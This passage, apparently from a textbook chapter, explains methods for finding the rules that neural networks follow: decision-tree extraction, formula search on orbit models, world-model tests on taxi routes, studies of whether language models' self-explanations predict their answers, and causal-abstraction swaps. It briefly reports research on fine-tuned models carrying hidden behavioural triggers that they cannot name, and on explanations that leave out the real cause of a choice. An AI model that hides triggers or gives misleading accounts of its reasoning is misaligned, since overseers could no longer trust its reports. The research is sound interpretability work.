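Consistency that comes from training can still be evidence of a general rule if it extends to tests unlike those in the training. A model trained only to ignore rewording might also start to handle negation consistently, both when it gives verdicts and when it judges other people's arguments. A general rule would explain this better than a habit learned for one kind of test. Testers can check for this only if they know which tests the developer trained on, and for commercial models they usually don't.

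## Rules recovered from a network's answers

Consistency checks can only exclude rules. To find one, an outsider can ask a network about many cases, search for a short rule or formula that fits the answers, and check it on fresh cases. If the search succeeds, the result is the network's implied rule, at least approximately. Computer scientists have extracted rules this way since the 1990s, and more recent studies have used a similar method to look for Newton's law of gravitation in networks that predict orbits.

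### Growing a decision tree

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published one of the best-known methods, TREPAN, in 1996. It builds a decision tree that imitates a trained network:

1. It takes some sample cases, usually the network's training cases, and replaces their labels with the network's own answers. The tree will therefore copy the network's mistakes too.
2. It looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates cases with different answers. It starts with single features, then tries questions of the form "does the case meet at least *m* of these *n* conditions?"
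3. Each question creates two branches. If too few cases reach a branch, TREPAN invents more cases that belong there and gets the network's answers to them.
4. For each branch, it multiplies the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those that the tree gets wrong. It extends the branch with the highest result first.
5. It stops when nearly all the cases on each branch get the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

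TREPAN has an advantage over ordinary tree-building programs because it invents cases. If a lender has 1,000 past applicants and each question splits them evenly, only about 31 are left on each branch after five questions, which is too few to choose a sixth question reliably.

On the single-node lending network, TREPAN would first split on whether the applicant has a guarantor, since the network approves all four kinds of applicant who have one and refuses three of the four who don't. A tree with only this question is wrong about one of the eight kinds, on the "no guarantor" branch. Adding a question there about whether the applicant has both a steady income and no past default separates the remaining answers perfectly, so the finished tree is the lending rule. TREPAN would build the same tree for the eight-unit network that stores every answer separately, because TREPAN uses only a network's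 answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, measure a recovered set of rules by the number and length of its rules and by its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

High fidelity can also be unimpressive. If a network refuses 95% of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 95%. A tester should therefore compare a recovered rule with the best rule that ignores the applicant, and measure its fidelity separately on the cases the network approves.

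### Checking the recovered rules

Some methods produce a list of separate if-then rules instead of a tree, and the rules may contradict each other or leave gaps. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, calls a set of rules consistent if some network could satisfy all of them, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input.

The rules "if there is a guarantor, approve" and "if there is a past default, refuse" are inconsistent, because no network can follow both for an applicant who has both a guarantor and a past default. Limiting the second rule to applicants without a guarantor makes the pair consistent but not exhaustive, since neither rule covers an applicant with no guarantor and no past default. Adding a rule to approve such applicants if and only if they have a steady income fills the gap.

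A consistent and exhaustive set of rules may still not fit the network being tested, so the tester also has to check the rules against that network. Wurm works out how hard these checks are for ReLU networks, a common type in which each inner node outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise.

| Check | Rules about ranges, such as "if income is over €2,000, approve" | Rules about direction, such as "more income never lowers the score" |
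|---|---|---|
| Does this network obey the rules? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Are the rules consistent? | co-NP-hard | easy, always yes |
| Are the rules exhaustive? | co-NP-hard | easy, always no |

For a co-NP-complete problem, one counterexample proves that the answer is no, but no known method quickly confirms every yes. A co-NP-hard problem is at least as difficult. The results for ranges also cover TREPAN's "at least *m* of *n*" conditions. Rules about direction are always consistent, because a network that gives everyone the same score satisfies them all, but they are never exhaustive, because that score could be any number.

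The proof for the first check turns logic puzzles into networks. For any puzzle of a certain standard type, we can build a network that outputs 1 if its input solves the puzzle and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to find out whether any such puzzle has a solution.

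This difficulty applies to someone who wants certainty about every input, not to someone who is content with the 90-question test.

Wurm also proves that a finite set of range rules can determine a ReLU network's exact output everywhere only if the output is constant. Suppose a network doubles its input. The rule "If the input is between 1 and 2, the output is between 2 and 4" is true of this network, but also of one whose output rises slightly faster at first and slightly slower later. Narrower ranges still allow such differences, though smaller ones. A finite set of rules can still determine every yes-or-no lending decision, but describing doubling requires a formula, *y* = 2*x*.

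### Newton's law from two networks

In symbolic regression, a program combines given operations, such as addition and division, into candidate formulas and prefers those that are both short and accurate. Two studies used the same program, PySR, to look for Newton's law of gravitation in networks trained on orbits. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

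Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of NASA data about the Sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each pair of bodies, one part of the network computes a vector from their separation and one adjustable number per body. The network applies this vector to one body and its opposite to the other, following Newton's third law. It then adds up the vectors on each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration, following Newton's second law. This design makes the vectors act as forces and the numbers as masses. Training had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

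Lemos and colleagues then ran the formula search on 500 of these arrows. It tested over a hundred million candidates, and the best-scoring one was

*F* = −*GM*₁*M*₂**r**/*r*³

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other. Since **r** has length *r*, this is the inverse-square law. The network's masses were wrong by 9.1% on average, and refitting them with the formula reduced this to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months.

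In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, a general sequence model with no forces built in, to predict where planets would be next. The model had 109 million weights and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stayed still.

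The formula search required forces, but this transformer outputs positions, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about 9,000 two-body systems to predict the strength of the force. They then collected its predictions for other systems and ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
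| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

None of these laws resembles Newton's, and three don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Lemos and colleagues studied only one solar system, so they have no comparable test of whether their law stays the same.

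### How far the formula depends on the set-up

The search could return five different formulas even if the transformer doesn't switch between five laws. The five samples came at random from the same pool of predictions, all made by a network with fixed weights, which is a single function. If a short formula fitted that function well, the search should have found it each time. When no short formula fits well, small differences between samples can decide which poor one the search returns. Vafa and colleagues list the formulas without saying how closely each one fits. Testing each formula on the other four samples would help to show whether any of them describes the network.

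The choice of operations also affected the results. Every formula in the table contains a sine or a cosine, but the search by Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Still, when Vafa and colleagues ran their search on the answers of a control system with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The main problem was therefore in the transformer's predictions.

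This control system also shows that a search can find a rule that nothing in the system corresponds to. The system generalises from exemplars, answering each new case by averaging the answers to the two most similar stored cases. Nothing in it corresponds to Newton's law, but Newton's law is still its implied rule.

Lemos and colleagues fitted their formulas to a component inside the network that could only act as a force, whereas Vafa and colleagues fitted theirs to answers to a new task that the transformer learned after its main training. The positions the transformer originally predicted fit Newton's laws closely. The poor formulas are evidence about how it extends what it learned about orbits to forces, not about how it predicts orbits.

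Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame two features of the transformer's design. The design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only partly. The model also had access to a long series of past positions, although in Newtonian mechanics the last two are enough to determine the next one around a given sun.

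Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding random noise to make the networks more robust. They then tried to estimate various quantities from weighted sums of the networks' internal activity. When the networks were given 100 past positions, these sums recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When the networks were given only two past positions, the sums recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9).

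Johannes Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses is as stateable as Newton's law, and the network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately. A tester who fails to recover Newton's law may have looked for the wrong rule. But Liu and colleagues didn't recover a formula from either network, and they used a simpler simulation in which the sun's pull never varied. Limiting the network to two positions also builds in a fact about Newtonian mechanics, though a much weaker one than the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues supplied.

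### Two routes to the same corner

Networks that produce sequences, such as driving directions, need a different test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider systems with a finite set of states. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection and its destination. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they must allow the same continuations, whatever streets they used.

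This gives two measures:

- **Compression** is the share of pairs of histories ending in the same state after which the network accepts the same continuations.
- **Distinction** uses histories that end in different states. Its recall is the share of the true differences between their continuations that the network respects, and its precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

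Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss serious failures. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal next move in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

The researchers turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into directions such as "north, east, east" and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

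| Routes in the training data | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes had learned little that would help it away from those routes. It completed 99% of journeys legally, but only 69% when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% when they replaced half of its turns, and 74% when they replaced three-quarters. But the map they drew from its directions contained impossible streets and flyovers.

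A compression score of 0.50 can make a network look worse than it is. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the test samples 30 continuations for each pair, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of them. A network that independently rejected each continuation 2.3% of the time would fail on about half of the pairs. Real failures probably cluster, but the score doesn't mean that the network rejects half of the continuations.

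More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it reached a compression of 0.65. A transformer also trained to predict its own next inner state reached 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that other changes to training raised compression on the shortest routes, though one version slightly lowered distinction.

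Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activity of the original network trained on random walks. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with over 99% accuracy. In 89% of tests, they could also use the activity and a legal turn to predict the next intersection's code. When they edited the activity to replace one intersection with another, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new intersection.

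They then repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network's inner activity correctly indicated that both routes had reached the same intersection. The failures came later, on long rides far from the destination, where the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Such situations were very rare in training. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the routes already taken, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

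Strengthening the correct signal raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, so interference explains part of the problem but perhaps not all of it. Many mix-ups are also harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, these networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

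### What a fit shows about the four claims

A good fit on fresh cases is evidence that a network's answers fit the rule, and reading the rule shows whether it is short and understandable. Like consistency tests, these checks don't show what produces the answers. In the study by Lemos and colleagues, a component of the network does compute the force, but we know this mainly because the researchers designed it.

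If the rules in the search fit a network's answers badly, that counts against those rules for the cases and vocabulary used. The network may still have an inner counterpart of the rule. For example, the taxi network's directions sometimes contradict the street map, yet its inner activity represents most of that map and affects its turns. To test whether an inner counterpart of a rule causes the answers, researchers have to intervene on the network or recover a program from its weights.

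None of these experiments tests whether a network can state its rule. The taxi and orbit networks output only turns, positions or forces, so they cannot state one.

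## Rules that models state about themselves

Unlike the taxi and orbit networks, a language model can explain its answers in words, and the explanation may contain a rule. If the rule is right, a tester gets it without searching through millions of formulas. But the rule may be wrong, like the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave its customer in the Austrian case. Researchers can find out by checking whether the explanation helps to predict the model's other answers, or by teaching a model a rule they already know and asking the model to state it.

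### Predicting the next answer

Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers should judge a language model's explanation by its simulatability, meaning how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers to counterfactual variants of a question. The observer can check these predictions without directly seeing what actually determined the model's answer, which is what a faithful explanation would report.

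Suppose a language model refuses a loan to an applicant with a steady income, a past default and no guarantor. An observer has to predict the model's decision if the same applicant finds a guarantor. She will predict approval if the model explained that it refused because of the default and the lack of a guarantor, but refusal if it explained that it never lends to people who have defaulted. If it explained only that it had considered all the circumstances, the explanation doesn't help her predict the decision. The tester then submits the new application and compares the model's answer with her prediction.

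The variant has to be close to the original case. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the variant asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction would then be weak evidence against the explanation.

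An observer can often predict the answer without any explanation, so her accuracy with one isn't enough to show that it helped. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had observers make each prediction both without the explanation and with it. They then calculated the normalised gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes (210 instead of 300 in 1,000 predictions). A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 has the same normalised gain. If explanations mislead observers more often than they help, the gain is negative.

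### Judgements about patients, employees and pedestrians

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven data sets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employee turnover, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each question described one case in words and asked for one of two answers. For most data sets, the variants were other real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided medically impossible patients. Each data set supplied 1,000 pairs, 7,000 in all. Five language models acted as observers.

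Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5% depending on the model, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The normalised gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. For two models, the researchers calculated the gain of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% from the model's explanations, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. This inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

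Mayne and colleagues then tested whether a model's explanation contains anything that another model couldn't have supplied. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage.

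The borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% as much gain as the originals. So most of the gain comes from things another capable model would also mention, such as that high blood sugar suggests diabetes. If all the models follow similar rules because they learned from similar texts, one model's explanation will describe the others' decisions fairly well. But the explanation may just remind the observer of a relevant fact.

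In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

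GPT-5.2's two answers contradict its stated rule but fit another short one, "if the numbers are equal, save the women". Two answers are too few to establish the second rule, especially as each model answered each question only once. A model that decided by tossing a coin would give this pair of answers a quarter of the time. A tester could ask each version of the question 20 times, then change the victims' ages and numbers to see how often the second rule predicts the answers.

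The broader results don't support the idea that models hide their use of sensitive features, though that example might suggest it. When models predicted incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead observers if the variant changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

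### Why other studies found less

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied models' odd responses to open-ended requests, most of them from real conversations. In one request, a user asked for an explanation of code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically giving 2 to 9. The input names had apparently misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

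In this study, observers had to predict whether an edit to the request would change a model's behaviour. The researchers tested the explanations of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on five observers of varying ability. Neither model's explanations helped. The researchers then trained each model on tens of thousands of explanations of its own behaviour. Claude Opus had worked these out for the smaller model, and the larger model had worked out its own, by editing requests and measuring the effects. After training, the models' explanations improved the weakest observers' predictions but made the strongest observers' predictions worse. These explanations gave specific causes with confidence and were often wrong.

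A model's written reasoning can also miss the cause of its choice. When asked to pick two television shows for a story from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit, but the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it only four times.

Two other studies reached intermediate results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker observer model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The observers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

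Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Similarly, a lender's explanation may make a customer feel that she understands the system much better while hardly improving her ability to predict it.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested three small models on questions about a passage of text, using another question about the same passage as the variant. Explanations written after the model answered raised the observer's accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before it answered raised accuracy by 18 to 24. However, reasoning about a passage can also reveal the answer to the variant. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that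 the passage doesn't mention the institution the new question is about. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 for those of the other two models, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3.

| Study | Task | Variants | Observers | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | judging a case from listed features | mostly real cases that differ in one or two features | five models | 11.0% to 36.5% fewer mistakes |
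| Karvonen and colleagues | open-ended requests with odd results | edited requests | five models | none before training, mixed after it |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | yes-or-no questions | altered questions | two models and 28 people | about 30 and 15 points for the models, 2 for people |
| Hong and Roth, passages | finding answers in a text | another question on the same text | one main model | 3 to 4 points, or 18 to 24 for prior reasoning |

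Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A patient's record lists a few features, and a variant changes one or two of them, so an explanation that names three features has a good chance of covering the change. In an open-ended request, the cause of the model's behaviour may be a variable's name or the order of a list, which an explanation can easily leave out. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so their results may understate how reliable explanations of ordinary answers are. Results from tidy patient records may overstate that reliability for ordinary requests.

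The results also depend on the kind of variant. Some of Hong and Roth's general-knowledge variants changed a premise, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. On these, people predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. The explanations often left out the new premise. On variants that changed only a word such as "all" or "most", people were right 82% of the time without explanations, which left little room for improvement.

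Stronger observers also tend to benefit less from explanations. They can work out more from the question and the original answer, and a wrong explanation does them more harm if they trust it. A gain measured with one observer therefore doesn't show how much a different observer would learn.

### Asking for a rule that the researchers know

Researchers who choose a rule themselves can check whether a model states it correctly. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models short strings of words labelled "True" or "False" according to rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to label new strings and, separately, state the rule. On the three types of rule that each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 7%.

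Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten types of rule with more than 90% accuracy, including on strings designed to mislead it, such as "parisian" in place of "paris". When they asked this model for its rules 200 times, it never gave a correct one. Even after training on correct statements of other rules, it failed completely on seven of the ten types.

These models are very old by current standards, but the experiment also shows that stating a rule correctly can be weak evidence that a model used it. GPT-4 had the labelled examples in front of it when it stated the rule, so it may have worked the rule out from them, as someone who had never labelled a string could, rather than reporting how it had labelled strings itself.

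In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used harder rules. The model saw sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and had to learn which ones were "wudsy". For 34 of the rules, this depended only on an object's own features, as in "circle or blue". For the other 78, which require first-order logic, it also depended on the rest of the set, as in "same colour as another object".

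After seeing all the training examples for each rule, GPT-4 could state an equivalent of 44.1% of the simpler rules but none of the first-order ones. For "the only blue object", it offered "small blue rectangle or triangle". No list of an object's own features can be equivalent to such a rule, because whether a blue triangle is wudsy depends on whether the set contains another blue object. Similarly, no rule about single applicants can match the decisions of the lender who decides on each day's applicants together.

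GPT-4's stated rules did fit its own labels about 96% of the time. But it wrote each rule before the labels in the same reply, so it could have used the rule to choose them. Its accuracy in the last quarter of each test was higher when it didn't have to state a rule (98.7% versus 93.4% on the simpler rules, and 73.7% versus 68.7% on the first-order ones). Perhaps it could use patterns that it couldn't put into words, and writing down a rule made it follow a worse one. This explanation is tentative because Loo and colleagues tested each rule only once per condition.

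Compared with people who had done the original version of this task, GPT-4 was more accurate than the bottom quarter on all of the simpler rules and about three-quarters of the first-order ones. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, matched people's labels much more closely after training on them, and accounted for 84.8% of the variation in their answers to new sets of objects. But the researchers didn't ask Gemma, the model that labelled most like people, to state its rules, so we don't know whether it would have stated better ones.

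In these two studies, a model could work out the rule from examples in its prompt. Betley, Bao and colleagues ruled this out in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by teaching models policies through fine-tuning and then asking about them in new conversations. One model learned always to take the riskier of two options from examples that never described this policy, and later described itself as inclined to take risks. Models that had learned to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure. Models that had learned to behave differently when a particular trigger was present could sometimes report that they had such a trigger, but by default they couldn't say what it was.

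"I take risks" is a short, true rule for a model that always takes the riskier option. Other models change their behaviour in response to a particular phrase, and for predicting their answers, knowing that phrase matters more than having a general description of the behaviour. An observer who knows only that some such phrase exists can't tell which answers it will change.

### Naming the smallest change

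A model can also explain a decision by stating what would have changed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested this kind of explanation for credit scores. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, could explain their decisions this way.

The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. For each task, the researchers collected a model's answers to every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer. They then asked the model to name a change that would reverse its answer, and tested that change in a new conversation.

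When the models could choose any change, their changes nearly always worked but were usually far too large. When o3 was asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. When told to make the smallest change, the models usually made one that was too small. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

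Suppose a lending model approves applicants who earn at least €1,900 a month and has refused someone who earns €1,600. The explanation "I would have approved you at €10,000" is true but doesn't help her, while "I would have approved you at €1,650" sounds helpful but is false. Both explanations reflect the fact that more income helps, but not where the model's threshold is.

Mayne and colleagues repeated the income task with 50 different wordings for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Of the changes that had failed to reverse the model's answer, 91.4% failed under every wording. Noise therefore doesn't explain the failures, and the model had a fairly stable decision threshold that it couldn't report.

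The lender can find the pass mark without relying on the model to report it. If more income never hurts an applicant, the lender can resubmit the application with an income halfway between €1,600 and €10,000, then keep halving the range that contains the pass mark. Ten resubmissions are enough to find it to within €10.

### Training models to describe their rules

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues showed in 2025 that training can improve a model's reports of how it makes choices. They taught GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between flats, between holidays, between loans and so on, using random weights for the features of each option. The models could report these weights fairly accurately. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, even about other decisions.

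Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a narrower task than with open-ended explanations. They trained their two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had read the same conversation. They also became more accurate about whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, a kind of question they hadn't been trained on.

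This improvement doesn't seem to depend on models having access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B could after the same training. The result was the same with the roles reversed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did find a small advantage for models' own explanations, but they hadn't trained the other models on the behaviour being explained. Training on thousands of examples may make up for a model's lack of access to another model's workings.

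Even an accurate report may have nothing to do with how the model decides. A model might learn a policy and a correct description of it separately, just as a driver might stop at red lights because she likes the colour and know from a book that drivers must stop. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for evidence that a model's decisions and reports have a common cause.

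They used a version of Plunkett's method, with 100 invented characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about the noise, price and other features of washing machines, each given as a weight from −100 to 100. The model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose between two machines for him, but never saw the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained its choices, and asked it in separate conversations to state the weights it was using.

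| Point in training | Match between its choices and the true weights | Match between its reports and its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

(The figures are correlations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.)

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose, and it never trained on reports. With the same training, smaller Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights also learned to choose well, but not to report their preferences accurately.

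Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character and made good choices, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The researchers gradually switched on the newly trained weights and estimated how much each part of them contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

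In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both depended most on the 38th of the model's 64 layers. In the inaccurate ones, reports also depended most on that layer, but choices depended most on the 49th. This fits the idea that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts that produce words to use it. Training only the early layers of a 14-billion-weight model made its reports much more accurate, which further supports this idea.

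They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect. This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than the similarity scores, which are only estimates.

However, the researchers built every accurate reporter on the version of the model from 3,000 steps, and every inaccurate one on the version from 1,000. Other differences between the two versions could therefore have contributed to the results. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score for a single model wouldn't show that its reports are wrong.

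### When a model cannot state its rule

After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B already chose washing machines largely according to a short rule with five numbers in it, which the researchers had written themselves. The model's own account of the rule was nearly useless. The fine-tuned version of GPT-3 applied even simpler rules, each a few words long, with over 90% accuracy, but couldn't state any of them. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore not good evidence that its answers don't follow one.

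People also have difficulty stating their own rules. Mill's dyer couldn't state his recipe, and in the original experiment with "wudsy" objects, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

Several things might also stop a model from stating a rule that its answers fit. It may store what it has learned where the parts that produce words can't use it, as Atkinson and colleagues suspect. The rule may need a vocabulary that the model doesn't use, as when GPT-4 described single objects and ignored the rest of the set. Or its training may have taught it to give the sort of reason people usually give, which would explain why a model mentions a show's popularity and leaves out its place on the list.

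A model that states a correct rule might not use it. For example, it may add two numbers by one method and describe another. But a tester who only wants to predict the model's answers can still check the stated rule with the 90-question test.

If the rule fails, the person testing it can look for a better one by changing the cases. For the random-number function, Karvonen and colleagues had another model try different names for the two inputs. Gemma got the range wrong about 87% of the time with "max" and "min", 57% with "upper" and "lower", 20% with "range" and "offset", and 3% with "a" and "b". The error became more common as the names sounded more like the limits of a range, which is a short and usable generalisation about the model's mistakes. An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars.

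## Looking for the rule inside the network

The lender's two-unit and eight-unit networks give the same answer about every applicant, so no one can tell them apart by questioning them. Someone who has a network's weights can also alter its inner activity and check whether its answers change as a proposed rule requires, or try to turn the weights into a short program.

### Swapping one step of a rule

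Suppose a network receives four shapes, and the proposed rule has two steps. The first checks whether the left two shapes match and whether the right two match. The second outputs "yes" if both checks gave the same result and "no" otherwise.

| Input | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle, circle, square, star | same | different | no |
| moon, sun, triangle, triangle | different | same | no |
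| first input, with the left result from the second | different | different | yes |

A researcher runs the network on the second input and records the activity that she thinks represents the result of the left-hand check. She then runs the network on the first input, replacing the corresponding activity with what she recorded. If the network follows the rule and she has found the right activity, its answer should change from "no" to "yes".

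This is a good test because the network doesn't answer "yes" to either input on its own. If she had accidentally copied over everything the network had computed about the second input, it would have answered "no". A single swap could still give the right answer by luck, so she repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network gives the answer the rule requires. If it does so for every such swap, the rule is a *causal abstraction* of the network. This condition is a precise version of Martin Davies's demand for a common cause.

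It's often hard to know which activity to swap, because the result of the left-hand check may be spread across many units that also do other things. Researchers therefore use a map, a reversible formula that converts a layer's activity into a new list of numbers. They choose some of these numbers to represent the step, swap them, and convert the result back. An automatic search adjusts the map until the swaps work as often as possible. Most studies use linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

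### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test becomes trivial if researchers may use any map. If a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some map makes every swap work. The proof assumes that each layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible answer, each layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

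The eight-unit lending network shows how a map can do this. Only one of its inner units is on at a time, and that unit identifies the applicant's exact combination of features. A map can translate the active unit into the two conditions of the lending rule, "has a guarantor" and "has a steady income and no past default". The researcher swaps the value of the second condition, and the map converts the result back into the network activity for an applicant who fits the new values. The network then gives its stored answer for that applicant, which agrees with the rule. Every swap works even though only the map computes the two conditions.

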